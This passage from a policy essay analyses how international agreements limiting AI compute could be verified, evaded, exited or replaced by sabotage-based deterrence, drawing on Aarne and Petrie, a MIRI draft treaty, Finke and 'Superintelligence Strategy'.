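| 2 times | 56% | 63% | 83% |
| 3 times | 37% | 42% | 56% |

Aarne and Petrie consider the top left figure reasonable and think verification could probably keep a cheat's chances below it. Their optimism depends mostly on the assumption that winning is worth only 1.5 times as much as joint restraint. At three times as much, with a 10 or 20 percent risk, even instant detection wouldn't make the agreement stable. If the risk is above 1 − 1/*V*, or a third when *V* is 1.5, cheating doesn't pay even for a country that is certain to win any race that doesn't end in catastrophe. (Aarne and Petrie give this threshold as 1/*V*, which doesn't follow from their formula.)

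The model also assumes the two sides are equally strong. A leader that expected to win 80 percent of open races would have a *q* of at least 80 percent, however quickly its rival detected the cheating. With *V* at 1.5 and a 10 percent risk, it would leave the agreement. It would stay only if it thought the risk was above about 17 percent, or if the agreement protected some of its lead. An American president who expects to win and doubts the danger is in much the same position, and better inspections wouldn't change his mind.

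An agreement may be more stable if the devices only report violations than if they also prevent them. When a device reports a violation, the other side can immediately use its own chips without limits. If the devices also block forbidden work, a country that secretly learns to disable them gains a large advantage while its rival's chips are still locked. But if the devices only report, every country keeps the hardware for a sudden and dangerous race if the agreement collapses. Blocking would be better if a brief violation could cause a catastrophe or give the violator a decisive advantage before anyone else responded.

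### Hidden sites and small projects

The most obvious objection is that a government could keep some chips off the register. It might claim to have lost them, which would be hard to disprove. Tracking new chips from the factory would help, but it wouldn't find those already in private hands. Scher and his coauthors propose to find these existing chips through sales records, mandatory reporting, intelligence and police work. Aarne and Petrie suggest chips that need regular permission to run, so that missing ones would eventually stop working.

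Random checks at the factory could catch tampering with the devices themselves, and would detect it much more reliably when many devices were altered. Aarne and Petrie suggest closely examining about one device in a thousand. Inspectors would then have about a 10 percent chance of finding at least one altered device if 100 had been altered, and a 63 percent chance if 1,000 had. They would be almost certain to find one if 29,000 had been altered, the number needed for the example run.

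Large projects also involve many people who might reveal a violation. The MIRI draft would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. A small, loyal team working inside a military facility is the hardest to detect, as parts of the Soviet biological weapons program showed.

A second objection is that AI might improve without large training runs. The draft addresses this with its research ban, which inspectors would enforce partly by tracking researchers. Scher and his coauthors estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Inspectors could interview them and notice if many disappeared from public work.

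This answer is much weaker than the one about hidden sites. A new approach to AI might need only a few researchers with ordinary computers, and the draft acknowledges that its agreement might not survive such a discovery. Harack and his coauthors partly address this with methods that should still work if algorithms improve rapidly and developers spread training across many small data centers, but inspectors would still need to know where the relevant chips are.

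### Secrets and power

Inspection can expose military and commercial secrets, and Chatham House doubts that China could let outsiders examine its models' weights. The neutral data center is meant to address this objection by keeping the weights hidden from the other side. Governments would still have to trust the technology to keep out the world's best spies.

The scope of an agreement also determines how intrusive it is. Baker and his coauthors consider only projects that use thousands of chips for months, a scope that would leave most universities and businesses alone. The MIRI treaty would cover anyone with more than 16 advanced chips, and it would include interviews with researchers and checks on where they work. Its limit is lower because better algorithms could let developers do more with fewer chips, so a treaty that is less intrusive at first may have to become more intrusive later.

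Critics also worry that a system for controlling the world's chips would give governments too much power. Scher and his coauthors reply that superintelligence itself could leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology. That reply is strong if you expect a company to build a controllable superintelligence soon, but less persuasive if you think superintelligence is far away, because the treaty's controls would begin immediately. The draft would also let the United States and China amend the treaty without any other member's consent.

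One way to limit the power to switch off chips is to use devices that only report what a chip has done. If the devices also enforced rules, changing the rules could require signatures from several countries. Aarne and Petrie point out that requiring more signatures would make the system harder to abuse but slower to act, and that the country most willing to take risks could veto new restrictions.

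### Leaving an agreement

Countries may be more willing to join an agreement if they know how they can leave it. Finke reviewed earlier treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found none that set conditions for ending once it had succeeded. An AI agreement needs such conditions more than most, because its members would give up large benefits until AI was safe enough.

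A fixed end date is easy to verify, but companies that expected the agreement to lapse could spend its last years preparing to race. An expert council could decide when AI was safe enough, but governments might disagree with the council about which risks mattered. Finke recommends a fixed period after which a new organization would set the conditions for relaxing the limits. Members could then raise the compute limit in steps instead of removing it all at once.

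Finke would let a country withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. If a country outside the agreement started building a large data center, it could finish in about four months at the fastest recorded pace, and Finke wants members to be able to respond before then. Scher and his coauthors would require 12 months' notice and make the departing country give up or disable its large groups of chips and its chipmaking equipment.

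The longer period protects the countries that stay, but it could discourage a country from joining if it feared a country outside the agreement. A major power that had decided to race might also just keep its chips. The MIRI draft mentions stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's registered chips. Such switches would make leaving much less attractive, but each country would have to trust its rival not to use them during an unrelated crisis.

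### Threatening sabotage instead

*Superintelligence Strategy* rejects a moratorium because armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid, and because nobody could verify compliance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose deterrence instead. A country that tried to dominate the world with superintelligence, or risked losing control of it, could expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Rivals would begin with spying and covert sabotage, and could escalate to open cyberattacks and, if those failed, strikes on data centers.

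"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that countries already deter each other from racing to dominate AI, because large data centers are vulnerable to sabotage. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long and raise the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars. A credible threat of sabotage removes the private gain that creates the trap, since a country can't benefit from a system that its rivals will destroy. Unlike a treaty, the threat could also deter a government that dismisses the risk of losing control of AI and would therefore never sign.

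However, the threat has to stay believable for as long as the danger lasts. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that deterrence is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's projects and can sabotage them. Hidden sites would therefore weaken deterrence as much as they would weaken a treaty. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that better surveillance and security could make covert sabotage and cyberattacks ineffective. Governments could then threaten only missile strikes, which could turn a dispute over AI into a war.

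Each side also has to know what would provoke an attack. A government might strike a data center that was only serving customers, or wait too long because a dangerous project looked harmless. For these reasons, Hendrycks and his coauthors want countries to explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centers away from cities, and allow inspections that protect secrets. They don't expect the standoff to last for decades.

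Deterrence would therefore need many of the same inspections as a treaty, and the MIRI treaty also relies on the threat of attack as a last resort. The main difference is that treaty members would agree on the limit beforehand and try other penalties first. Without an agreed limit, each government would have to guess how far it could go before its rival attacked.
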